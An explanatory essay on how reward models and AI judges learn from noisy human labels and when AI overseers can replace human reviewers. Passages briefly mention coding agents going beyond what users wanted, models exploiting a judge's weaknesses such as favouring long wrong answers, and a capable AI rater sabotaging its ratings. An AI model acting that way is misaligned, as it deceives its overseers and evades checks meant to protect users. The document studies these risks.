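The developer takes a language model and replaces the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the score r. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

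P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If the score were a weighted sum of measured cues, training would be the same as the logistic regression on cue differences that an analyst uses for pairwise verdicts. But a reward model learns its own cues from the text and can combine them in almost any way.

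With enough labels, the best-fitting probability for a pair is the share of raters who chose A. If 75 per cent chose A, the score gap is 1.10. Suppose the raters are careless and 30 per cent of their labels flip at random. The share choosing A drops to 60 per cent and the gap to 0.41, but A still scores higher. Random flips shrink the gaps but don't reverse them if fewer than half of the labels flip.

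*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found this pattern when it randomly flipped labels in several preference datasets. The reward models performed as well as before until the share of flipped labels passed a threshold, though their probabilities moved towards 0.5. On one dataset, flipping 30 per cent of the labels reduced the average gap between the models' confidence and accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086, which suggests that they had been overconfident.

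Real raters probably make more errors when two answers are close in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates such raters by calculating the chance of a correct label from the quality gap, using the same formula with the gap multiplied by a constant. These errors are useful because their frequency shows how far apart two answers are, while perfect raters would reveal only which one was better.

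More labels don't correct mistakes that most raters share. If 75 per cent of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to the correct one, the wrong answer gets the higher score, and extra labels only make the estimate of the gap between them more precise.

### Where the analogy breaks

A linear model of a judge can only compute a weighted sum, but a neural network can also learn the ways the judge consistently departs from one. If raters forgive factual errors only in long, polite answers, a network can learn that exception and apply it to every answer.

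This changes how much a developer can expect to gain. In the earlier example of a human judge with a reliability of 0.80, a network that learned all the judge's uninformative habits would reach an achievement of 0.57, the same as unlimited averaging. The linear model would reach 0.64. The network can do better than the linear model when the judge's habits reflect real knowledge.

A large network can also memorise noise. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), a reward model trained on the pairs with the strongest preferences learned surface patterns, and its training loss quickly fell to zero. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) trained models on simulated comparisons corrupted to different degrees, then tested them on clean data. Models trained on noisier comparisons had greater regret, meaning that relying on them lost more reward,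 and their results varied more from run to run.

How long training lasts therefore matters. Zhao (2023), in *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher*, trained a small language model to analyse sentence structure using labels from Codex, a model about 800 times its size. Codex had seen 50 human-labelled examples. On newspaper sentences, the student scored 77.2 out of 100 on an accuracy measure, and Codex scored 74.5. The student learned the more accurate labels first, and midway through training some of its predictions were better than the labels. With further training, it fitted the bad labels too. Training only on the labels that the student had fitted most closely raised its score to 78.1.

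Reward models also don't average raters' verdicts in the way the formula implies. The score gap between two answers should be small when raters are split, but *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found gaps similar to those when raters agreed, even in models trained on every rater's label. A developer can't assume from a large gap that raters agreed. Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer may help. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that models trained on graded preferences made far fewer errors in which the score gap was large.

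### Imitators that outperform their sources

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, asked whether human performance limits an AI system that learns by predicting what people would do. Chess is a clean test because players have numerical ratings. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models to predict the next move in records of online games. They trained three models on games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. With the sampling temperature close to zero, the first two played at a level of about 1,500, but the third did not outperform the players whose games it was trained on.

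The temperature matters because the model has learned how often players choose each move. If 60 per cent of players find the good move in a position and the others blunder, a model that samples moves as often as the players made them will also blunder 40 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model can't beat its best source on average. At a very low temperature, the model always plays the most common move, which amounts to a majority vote. Choosing the answer with the highest reward score removes raters' random errors in a similar way.

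Lowering the temperature of the 1,000-rated model raised its estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average. The gain came mainly from a few positions, and it exceeded 5 points in some.

A majority vote helps only if people make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is why the model trained on players up to 1,500 didn't improve. These players' moves were less varied than weaker groups' moves, though the comparison covers only common positions, mainly in openings and endgames. They also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

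Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this route denoising in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They tested it with simulated experts who wrote about invented people and places. Each expert knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. After training on texts by 100 of these experts, GPT-2, an early language model, completed more than 80 per cent of the facts correctly.

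That result depends on having many possible wrong answers. About 20 of the 100 experts agree on the true answer, while the other 80 scatter across many false ones. A preference verdict has only one wrong option, so if each rater were right about a pair 20 per cent of the time, the majority would almost always be wrong. A reward model therefore benefits from denoising only if its raters are right more than half the time on each kind of pair.

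Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often share misconceptions, and voting fails when they do. A model can still outperform its sources if people write mostly about what they know, which the paper calls selection. When enough experts did this, the model became almost perfectly accurate, even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts. Developers could use the same effect by having doctors judge medical answers and lawyers judge legal ones. If they assign pairs of answers to raters at random, the majority verdict will reflect any misconception that most raters hold.

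Abreu and colleagues' final route, generalisation, requires the model to combine facts that no single expert knew all of. A larger language model got 34 per cent of such questions right, and over 60 per cent when it wrote out the intermediate step. Simple shortcuts got 20 per cent. The model adds something that is in none of the verdicts, which a linear model of a judge can't do.

### Weak teachers and strong students

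In weak-to-strong training, a developer fine-tunes a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues showed in 2023 that GPT-4 could outperform GPT-2 after learning from GPT-2's labels, as Awano and Suzuki (2026) recount in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

The standard measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

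PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. With a teacher accuracy of 60 per cent, a student accuracy of 75 per cent and a ceiling of 80 per cent, the PGR is 0.75.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used AI agents to look for better training methods. The student was a judge that had to pick the better of two chat answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. The table shows five of the agents' methods.

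| Method | PGR | Treatment of the teacher's labels | What it takes from the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS + Evolution Strategy | 0.93 | Gives more weight to labels that match the strong model's internal states | A direction in its internal states, found without labels, and its consistency when answers swap places |
| EM Posterior | 0.78 | Estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong | Its own preferences before training |
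| Overlap Density | 0.75 | Keeps the half that best fits the strong model's view of which cases are alike | Its internal states |
| MDL Curriculum | 0.68 | Starts with the teacher's most confident labels | Nothing beyond ordinary fine-tuning |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Softens labels that are hard to learn | How quickly it learns each case |

Both denoising and existing knowledge seem to contribute, and the best methods relied heavily on existing knowledge. The MDL method only changes the order of the teacher's labels, but it still recovered about two-thirds of the gap. The human researchers had also tried training on confident labels, and none of their methods exceeded 0.23, so small details of a method can matter a lot. These results can't completely separate denoising from existing knowledge, because even ordinary fine-tuning builds on what the student learned beforehand.

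The failures also suggest that these methods depend on what the model already knows. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues explain that the second method depends on the student's untrained judgments, which were much weaker on code. When they tried the EM method on Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. The base model's own preferences were too weak to correct the labels, though the team had tried only a simple way of eliciting those preferences.

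The agents could also submit as many predictions for scoring as they liked, and they selected methods using the same score that measured their success. This probably inflated some of the highest values on the chat data.

Awano and Suzuki explain theoretically how existing knowledge helps. They analyse simple two-layer networks in which the student already knows roughly where a relevant feature lies, but not its exact direction. The student can find the direction from the teacher's labels, and the number of cases it needs depends on the size of the region it has to search. Its error can't fall below a level set by the teacher's own error and by how many training cases concern other tasks. A strong student can therefore end up with better matching (G) than its teacher, which a bootstrapped linear model can't, but it still inherits some of the teacher's steady errors.

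### Refitting a judge to human scores

A developer with some human scores can correct a judge's weights more directly. In *Quantitative LLM Judges*, Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025) had an LLM judge write an explanation and a score for each answer. They converted each explanation into numbers that represent its meaning, then fitted a regression to predict the human score from those numbers and the judge's score.

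Bootstrapping would fit the same regression to the judge's own scores, so it would keep any mistaken weight the judge gives to length. Fitting the regression to human scores instead makes it an outcome model, with those scores as the criterion, and can shrink that weight or reverse its sign. The model will still reproduce any mistake that the human scorers share.

Refitting a judge can greatly reduce its squared error while barely improving its correlation with human scores. On a set of summaries scored from 1 to 7, the refit reduced the average squared error of a judge called Prometheus from 6.35 to 2.63 but raised its correlation with the human scores only from 0.317 to 0.323. If the refitted scores have the right mean and spread, these figures imply that shifting and rescaling the original scores would have reduced the error to about 2.64. Almost all of the gain on this set therefore came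 from correcting the judge's scale rather than from better weights.

On answer pairs designed to mislead judges with fluent but flawed text, refitting a judge based on Llama-3.1-8B with 680 training pairs raised its accuracy from 62 to 80 per cent and its correlation with the correct choices from 0.23 to 0.66. On a large set of pairs ranked by GPT-4, the same kind of refit scored 64 per cent, compared with 71 per cent when the judge compared the answers directly.

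The refit doesn't show which weights were wrong, because the numbers that represent an explanation have no individual meaning. A reward model built as a weighted sum of named attributes would show this. Awano and Suzuki assume that the true reward is a sum of separate components, but their model is theoretical and its components are unnamed. Cao and colleagues' refitted judges, which use 87 named attributes, are closer to that kind of reward model. HelpSteer2, a dataset that Sahoo and colleagues also used, has human ratings of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity as well as overall helpfulness. Someone who fitted a weighted sum to those ratings could check directly whether the weight on verbosity had the wrong sign.

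### What selection does to the components

Developers use a judge's scores to choose answers, so the judge has to be accurate on the highest-scoring answers in particular. An answer can score high because it is good or because the judge overrates it, so a disproportionate number of the chosen answers are overrated.

If a judge's scores correlate at 0.50 with true quality and both are normally distributed, the top-scoring answer of 100 will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average in score but only about 1.25 above average in quality. The judge is also less accurate among the answers it scores highest. A correlation of 0.80 across all answers falls to about 0.48 among the top-scoring tenth.

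In this example, quality still rises as the developer chooses from more answers. Training against a judge can do more damage, because the model being trained changes whatever is easiest to change. If the judge relies on length, its G falls sharply once the model learns to write long wrong answers. The lens model equation still holds for the new answers, but all of its terms may change, and components measured on ordinary cases no longer describe the judge.

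Even random errors in the training labels can cause problems when a reward model is used to select outputs. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) trained reward models on simulated raters' preferences and flipped 0, 17.5, 25 or 35 per cent of the labels. Without flips, choosing from more samples kept improving the results. The lowest rate tested at which further selection made the results worse (over-optimisation) was 25 per cent. This is probably because a limited set of labels leaves some noise in the reward model as fixed errors, and selection favours outputs that those errors overrate.

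*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how much a judge helps when it chooses among answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but choosing the top-scoring answer captured only 21.0 per cent of the possible improvement over a random choice. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 25 per cent for guessing.

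The correlation was misleading because most of the variation in scores was between prompts. Some prompts led to poor answers from every model, and the judge gave those answers low scores, but this doesn't help anyone choose between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27. A smaller test with five other judges showed the same gap between the overall and within-prompt correlations.

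| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Possible improvement captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

An analyst applying the lens model equation to this kind of judge should therefore calculate the equation's terms within prompts. The choice of test answers also affects the correlation. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the good ones apart.

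GPT-5 did poorly partly because it used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied about two-thirds of the time. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, ties almost disappeared and the share of the possible improvement it captured rose from 21.1 to 61.2 per cent. Some pairs in that test included an obviously bad answer, which raised the figure. With four answers and a fixed amount of text, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

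Rescaling the scores to match the reference raised the overall correlation by about 23 per cent on average but left the choices almost unchanged, because rescaling can't put a lower-scoring answer above a higher-scoring one. A refit like Sahoo and colleagues' can change that order because it also uses the judge's explanation. Landesberg tested a single round of selection with fixed judges, so the results don't show what happens when a model trains against a judge for thousands of steps.

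### How trained judges age

A trained judge can become less accurate even if nobody optimises against it, because the models it judges keep changing. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. They trained the judges from three base models, using three training methods. Each case paired a correct answer to a difficult mathematics problem with an incorrect one from the same model.

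All nine judges were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Their training may have been out of date, or stronger models may make mistakes that are harder for any judge to spot. To test whether outdated training contributed, Singh and colleagues also trained judges on the newer answers and tested both groups on the same cases. The retrained judges were more accurate in all nine comparisons, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so outdated training explained at least part of the drop.

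The retrained judges lost little on older answers, scoring between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than judges trained on those answers. Continuing to train an old judge on new answers also worked fairly well. For the three judges trained this way, the accuracy gap between newer and older answers shrank from 1.6–5.5 points to 0.4–2.9 points.

In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were also less accurate on questions they hadn't seen in training than on new answers to training questions, by as much as 10.2 points. The drop can be even larger when the type of text changes, as it was when Laubrock's news-trained judges were given chat messages. A developer who tests a judge on held-out answers to the training questions will therefore tend to overestimate its accuracy on new questions from users.

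## What the findings predict for replacing human overseers

A company that replaces human approvers with an AI overseer needs to know whether the overseer will make fewer mistakes than the people did. The lens model equation and the research on human judges suggest four predictions. All four are inferences, because the published comparisons of overseers with people report error rates but not matching (G) or consistency (R_s).

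| Prediction (inferred) | Reason |
|---|---|
| An overseer that imitates people will beat a typical person where people are noisy or inexpert | Imitation removes random errors, and inexpert people know little that a model would lose |
| It will gain little over experts who use information the model lacks | The loss of that information cancels most of the gain from consistency |
| It can't achieve more than G R_e if it only reproduces people's linear weights | The weights stay the same, so any mistake in them stays too |
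| Copies of one overseer will repeat the same mistakes | They share one set of weights |

A neural network can learn nonlinear patterns as well as linear weights. If it learned everything repeatable in a person's verdicts and nothing else, its achievement would be r_a / √ρ, where r_a is the person's achievement and ρ is the reliability of their verdicts. A network imitating a careless approver with an achievement of 0.20 and a reliability of 0.25 would reach 0.40. A network imitating an expert with an achievement of 0.60 and a reliability of 0.90 would reach only 0.63.

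### People who approve a coding agent's commands

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, often after asking for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human reviewers with a classifier that makes the same decision automatically. In its experiment, 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

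The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. If the later commands were no harder to recognise, the testers' decline was a loss of consistency. But it explains little of the gap between them and the classifier, because they missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Either they weren't reading the prompts or they didn't recognise the danger, and the experiment doesn't show which.

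These results show that an automated overseer can do better than inattentive people. The classifier is a language model that applies written rules, not an imitation of the testers. An overseer trained on the testers' verdicts might have done worse than they did, because they approved 86 per cent of the dangerous commands, and an overseer that copied their most common verdict would have approved nearly all of them.

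Imitation could still work if the developer used the overseer's estimate of how likely people are to refuse a command. Claude Code users refuse about 3 per cent of permission prompts. If the testers behaved like ordinary users, a 14 per cent refusal rate would be well above average, and the developer could block any command with an estimate above, say, 8 per cent. The first prediction therefore depends on where the developer sets the threshold.

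The experiment with testers gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Employees had refused some of those actions themselves, so the sample includes cases that people can catch. Anthropic does not present the classifier as a replacement for careful human review. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a significantly higher miss rate.

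Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar automated reviewer that OpenAI uses in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. The reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of real requests that users had approved, and caught 90.3 per cent of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped. They give no error rate for the people it replaced. If those users approved requests as readily as Anthropic's testers did, the 99.1 per cent shows that the reviewer rarely interrupts people, but not that the actions it approves are safe.

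Content moderation is also shifting from people to AI. Meta plans to rely less on outside moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that AI systems caught more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. These results come from Meta's own early tests, and the number of mistakes depends on whose verdict counts as correct.

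### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast cancer screening has produced stronger evidence, because researchers can compare verdicts with later diagnoses. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

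Screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 per cent without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Radiologists still read every mammogram, so the trial did not test replacing them. AI support also cut reading work by 44.2 per cent, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

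The software didn't learn mainly by imitating people, so the result doesn't show the predicted gain from imitating them more consistently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) says that version 1.7 of Transpara, the program in the trial, was trained on more than 200,000 mammograms, with over 10,000 biopsy-confirmed cancers, including some that earlier readers had missed. A summary of version 1.7.0, which Innolitics reproduces from the files of the US medical regulator, the FDA, also describes training on biopsy-proven cancers, and so does an FDA (2024) summary of a later version.

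This makes Transpara closer to an outcome model, so the trial can't test the predictions about overseers that imitate people. Human judgment still affects the training data, because doctors usually order a biopsy only after a reader or a symptom has raised suspicion. Including cancers that readers missed reduces this problem.

The 80.5 per cent figure also depends on what counts as a cancer worth finding. The review gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one, fell only from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. If all of the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about as much. Many of the extra cancers were therefore probably slow-growing, and the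 detection rate doesn't show how many women benefited from early detection.

### Copies and second readers

Lehnen and colleagues ran the same algorithm alongside two radiologists on mammograms from 15,356 women in Germany. A panel of radiologists then discussed every mammogram that the algorithm or either reader had flagged.

| Readers | Cancers found | Women referred to the panel | Women recalled for tests |
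|---|---|---|---|
| Average radiologist | 76.5% | 887 | 494 |
| Software | 88.7% | 1,223 | 424 |
| Two radiologists | 91.3% | 1,403 | 689 |
| One radiologist and software | 96.5% | 1,848 | 704 |
| Two radiologists and software | 100% | 2,264 | 838 |

The figure is 100 per cent because the study counted only the 115 cancers that at least one of the three readers had flagged. The software was more sensitive than the average radiologist partly because it flagged more women.

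Adding a second radiologist raised the share of cancers found from 76.5 to 91.3 per cent. As the fourth prediction implies, a second copy of the software would add nothing if it gave each image the same score as the first. But the software and the radiologists often missed different cancers. The software found 13 of 14 invasive lobular cancers, while the average radiologist found half. It missed 4 of 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, though, while the average radiologist missed about 2.

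Twelve cases are too few to show that the software is worse at finding triple-negative cancers. But if it is, every clinic that uses it will have the same weakness.

Repeated runs of one language model also share mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers and scored it against careful human ratings. The fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and the most common verdict became final. If each run had been right 70 per cent of the time and the runs had erred independently, a majority vote between two options would have been wrong in fewer than 1 case in 300. The actual final verdict was wrong 12.3 per cent of the time. The published figures imply that on about 125 sentences, more than 62 per cent of the runs gave the same wrong verdict.

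### Combining people with an overseer

Jain and colleagues also tested whether people could correct the fact-checker. When 62 per cent or fewer of its runs agreed, they replaced its verdict with a majority vote of human raters. They did this for 280 sentences, on which the fact-checker was right 60.5 per cent of the time and the human majority 71.3 per cent. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent, even though the human majority was right on only 80.6 per cent of the full set. They chose the cut-off using the same sentences, which probably inflates the gain slightly, but a range of other cut-offs also produced a gain. The method can't correct errors on which more than 62 per cent of the runs agreed. There were about 125 of these, more than half of the fact-checker's total.

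The combined accuracy rose further, to 91.3 per cent, when people saw the web pages and quotations that the fact-checker had found but not its verdict. Showing them its reasoning and verdict made them more accurate when the verdict was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

That help stopped being useful as people gained experience. In a later round, people working alone averaged 82.7 per cent accuracy, up from 75.1. Evidence alone no longer helped, and people who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence did worse than those who worked alone. The fact-checker's lead over a typical person had shrunk from 12.6 to 5.0 percentage points. This fits the prediction that automation gains less over skilled people, though practice isn't the same as having information the model lacks.

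The lens model equation can be extended to show how much a person could add to a formula. If a developer combines a linear outcome model with a person's verdicts, using the best possible weights, the squared accuracy of the combination is:

R_e² + C² (1 − R_e²)

Only unmodelled agreement (C) can raise accuracy above the outcome model's, because that model already uses the measured cues as well as a weighted sum can. If R_e is 0.79, the experts' average C of 0.17 would raise accuracy from 0.79 to 0.80, and a C of 0.40 would raise it to 0.83.

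A developer who doesn't know the best weights might average the person's and the model's standardised scores, but this can be less accurate than using the model alone because it brings back the person's inconsistency and mistaken weights. For a judge with the average human values, the combined score would have an accuracy of 0.73, compared with 0.79 for the model. C would have to exceed about 0.36 for the combined score to be more accurate than the model alone.

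Some people know enough to improve a statistical model's forecasts. In 1990, Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch compared models with managers who forecast catalogue sales and coupon use. The average of the two forecasts was more accurate than either alone. Managers can notice changes in fashion or competition that a model's data don't record, just as a clinician can know about a patient's broken leg when a formula doesn't include it.

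But a person who isn't paying attention adds very little, even to an imperfect overseer. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of them. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers refused 5 per cent of the commands the classifier missed and 15 per cent of those it blocked, so the two tended to miss the same ones.

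Another reason to keep people involved, according to Jain and colleagues, is that a mixed team may be harder to deceive. A model trained to satisfy an AI rater may learn to exploit that rater's weaknesses, and a person might notice. A capable AI rater might also sabotage its own ratings. The accuracy figures don't test either possibility, because they come from chatbot answers that nobody designed to fool a rater.

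### How many human labels a judge can save

A developer who keeps people only to check the AI still has to pay for their labels. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved a limit on how many of those labels an AI judge can replace.

In their setting, a developer wants to know what share of a new model's answers are correct. Experts label a small number of answers, and a judge cheaply marks a very large number as right or wrong. The judge's average mark may be biased, so the developer uses the expert labels to estimate the bias and correct for it. For any unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box, the judge can reduce the number of labels needed by at most this factor:

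1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the judge's achievement, the correlation between its marks and the true ones. A judge with an achievement of 0.50 reduces the number of labels by a factor of at most 1.33. A judge needs an achievement of at least 0.71 to halve the number.

The main theorem applies when the judge's marks are correct at least half of the time, but no more often than the answers of the model it judges. In that case, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can save at most half of the labels, however many answers it marks.

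The following examples show how many labels the best method would need to match the precision of 1,000 human labels used without a judge. In each case, the judge marks 90 per cent of answers correctly.

| Model's correct answers | Right answers rejected, per 1,000 | Wrong answers accepted, per 1,000 | ρ² | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 40 | 0.24 | 758 |
| 90% | 100 | 0 | 0.44 | 556 |
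| 60% | 60 | 40 | 0.63 | 370 |

When the model answers 90 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly, the judge makes as many mistakes as the model. Even if the judge catches all 100 wrong answers, it also rejects 100 right ones, so only half of its rejections are justified. The same judge is much more useful with the weaker model, which gives 400 wrong answers per 1,000 questions.

The number of labels needed also depends on how the developer corrects for the judge's bias. In the first example, simply subtracting the estimated bias would require about 1,107 labels, more than the developer would need without the judge, because the judge's errors add noise to the estimate. The best method mixes this corrected estimate with the plain average of the human labels, giving the corrected estimate a weight of about 45 per cent.

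Dorner and colleagues calculated how far AI judges could reduce the number of trusted labels needed to evaluate older models on two benchmarks, one of multiple-choice questions and one of chatbot answers. When judges marked answers right or wrong, the reduction was less than twofold, except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting judges give probabilities instead increased the reduction, but the twofold limit still held for the standard correction method when the judge was no better than the model it judged.

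Judging can be easier than answering, and the theorem allows for this. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. Outside information about the judge's errors might also help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate. But these rates can differ between models, so a developer can't safely reuse rates measured on an old model for a new one.

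The same limit applies to human judges. If crowdworkers are less accurate than the model they check, using their labels can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half. Replacing the crowdworkers with an equally accurate AI judge would cut costs, but the developer would still need the experts.

### When people define the right answer

The theorem assumes that expert labels are correct, but there is no answer key for qualities such as tact. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. They think people will have to stay involved even if AI becomes better at everything else, partly because human values keep changing.

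If one person's verdicts are the criterion, that person's achievement is always 1, so the lens model equation can't measure their skill. For an AI judge, G then measures how closely its weights match that person's. A low G means the judge misrepresents the person, even if an outsider would prefer the judge's verdicts.

People can be wrong about shared values, though, if the criterion is what a whole population thinks. If the verdicts of any two people have a correlation of 0.40, one person's verdicts have a correlation of about 0.63 with the average of a large population. An AI judge whose verdicts had a correlation of 0.80 with that average would be a better guide to the population's views than a typical member, although the population would still define what is right.

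Even if an AI system could predict what people would decide, its developer would still have to ask people for some real verdicts to check the predictions. Jain and colleagues also doubt that AI could work out what people want in completely new situations. The developer also has to decide which verdicts count, because people may choose one answer at a glance and another after an hour of discussion. An AI judge can have a high G against the first answer and a low G against the second.

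G can also rise because people have changed to match the judge. In the fact-checking experiments, seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict led people to adopt its mistakes, which could be detected by comparing their answers with independent labels. If the AI had been scored against those people's opinions instead, their adopting its mistakes would have counted as better matching. Developers can reduce this risk by collecting human verdicts before people see the AI's, but that won't remove the influence of AI advice people have already absorbed.
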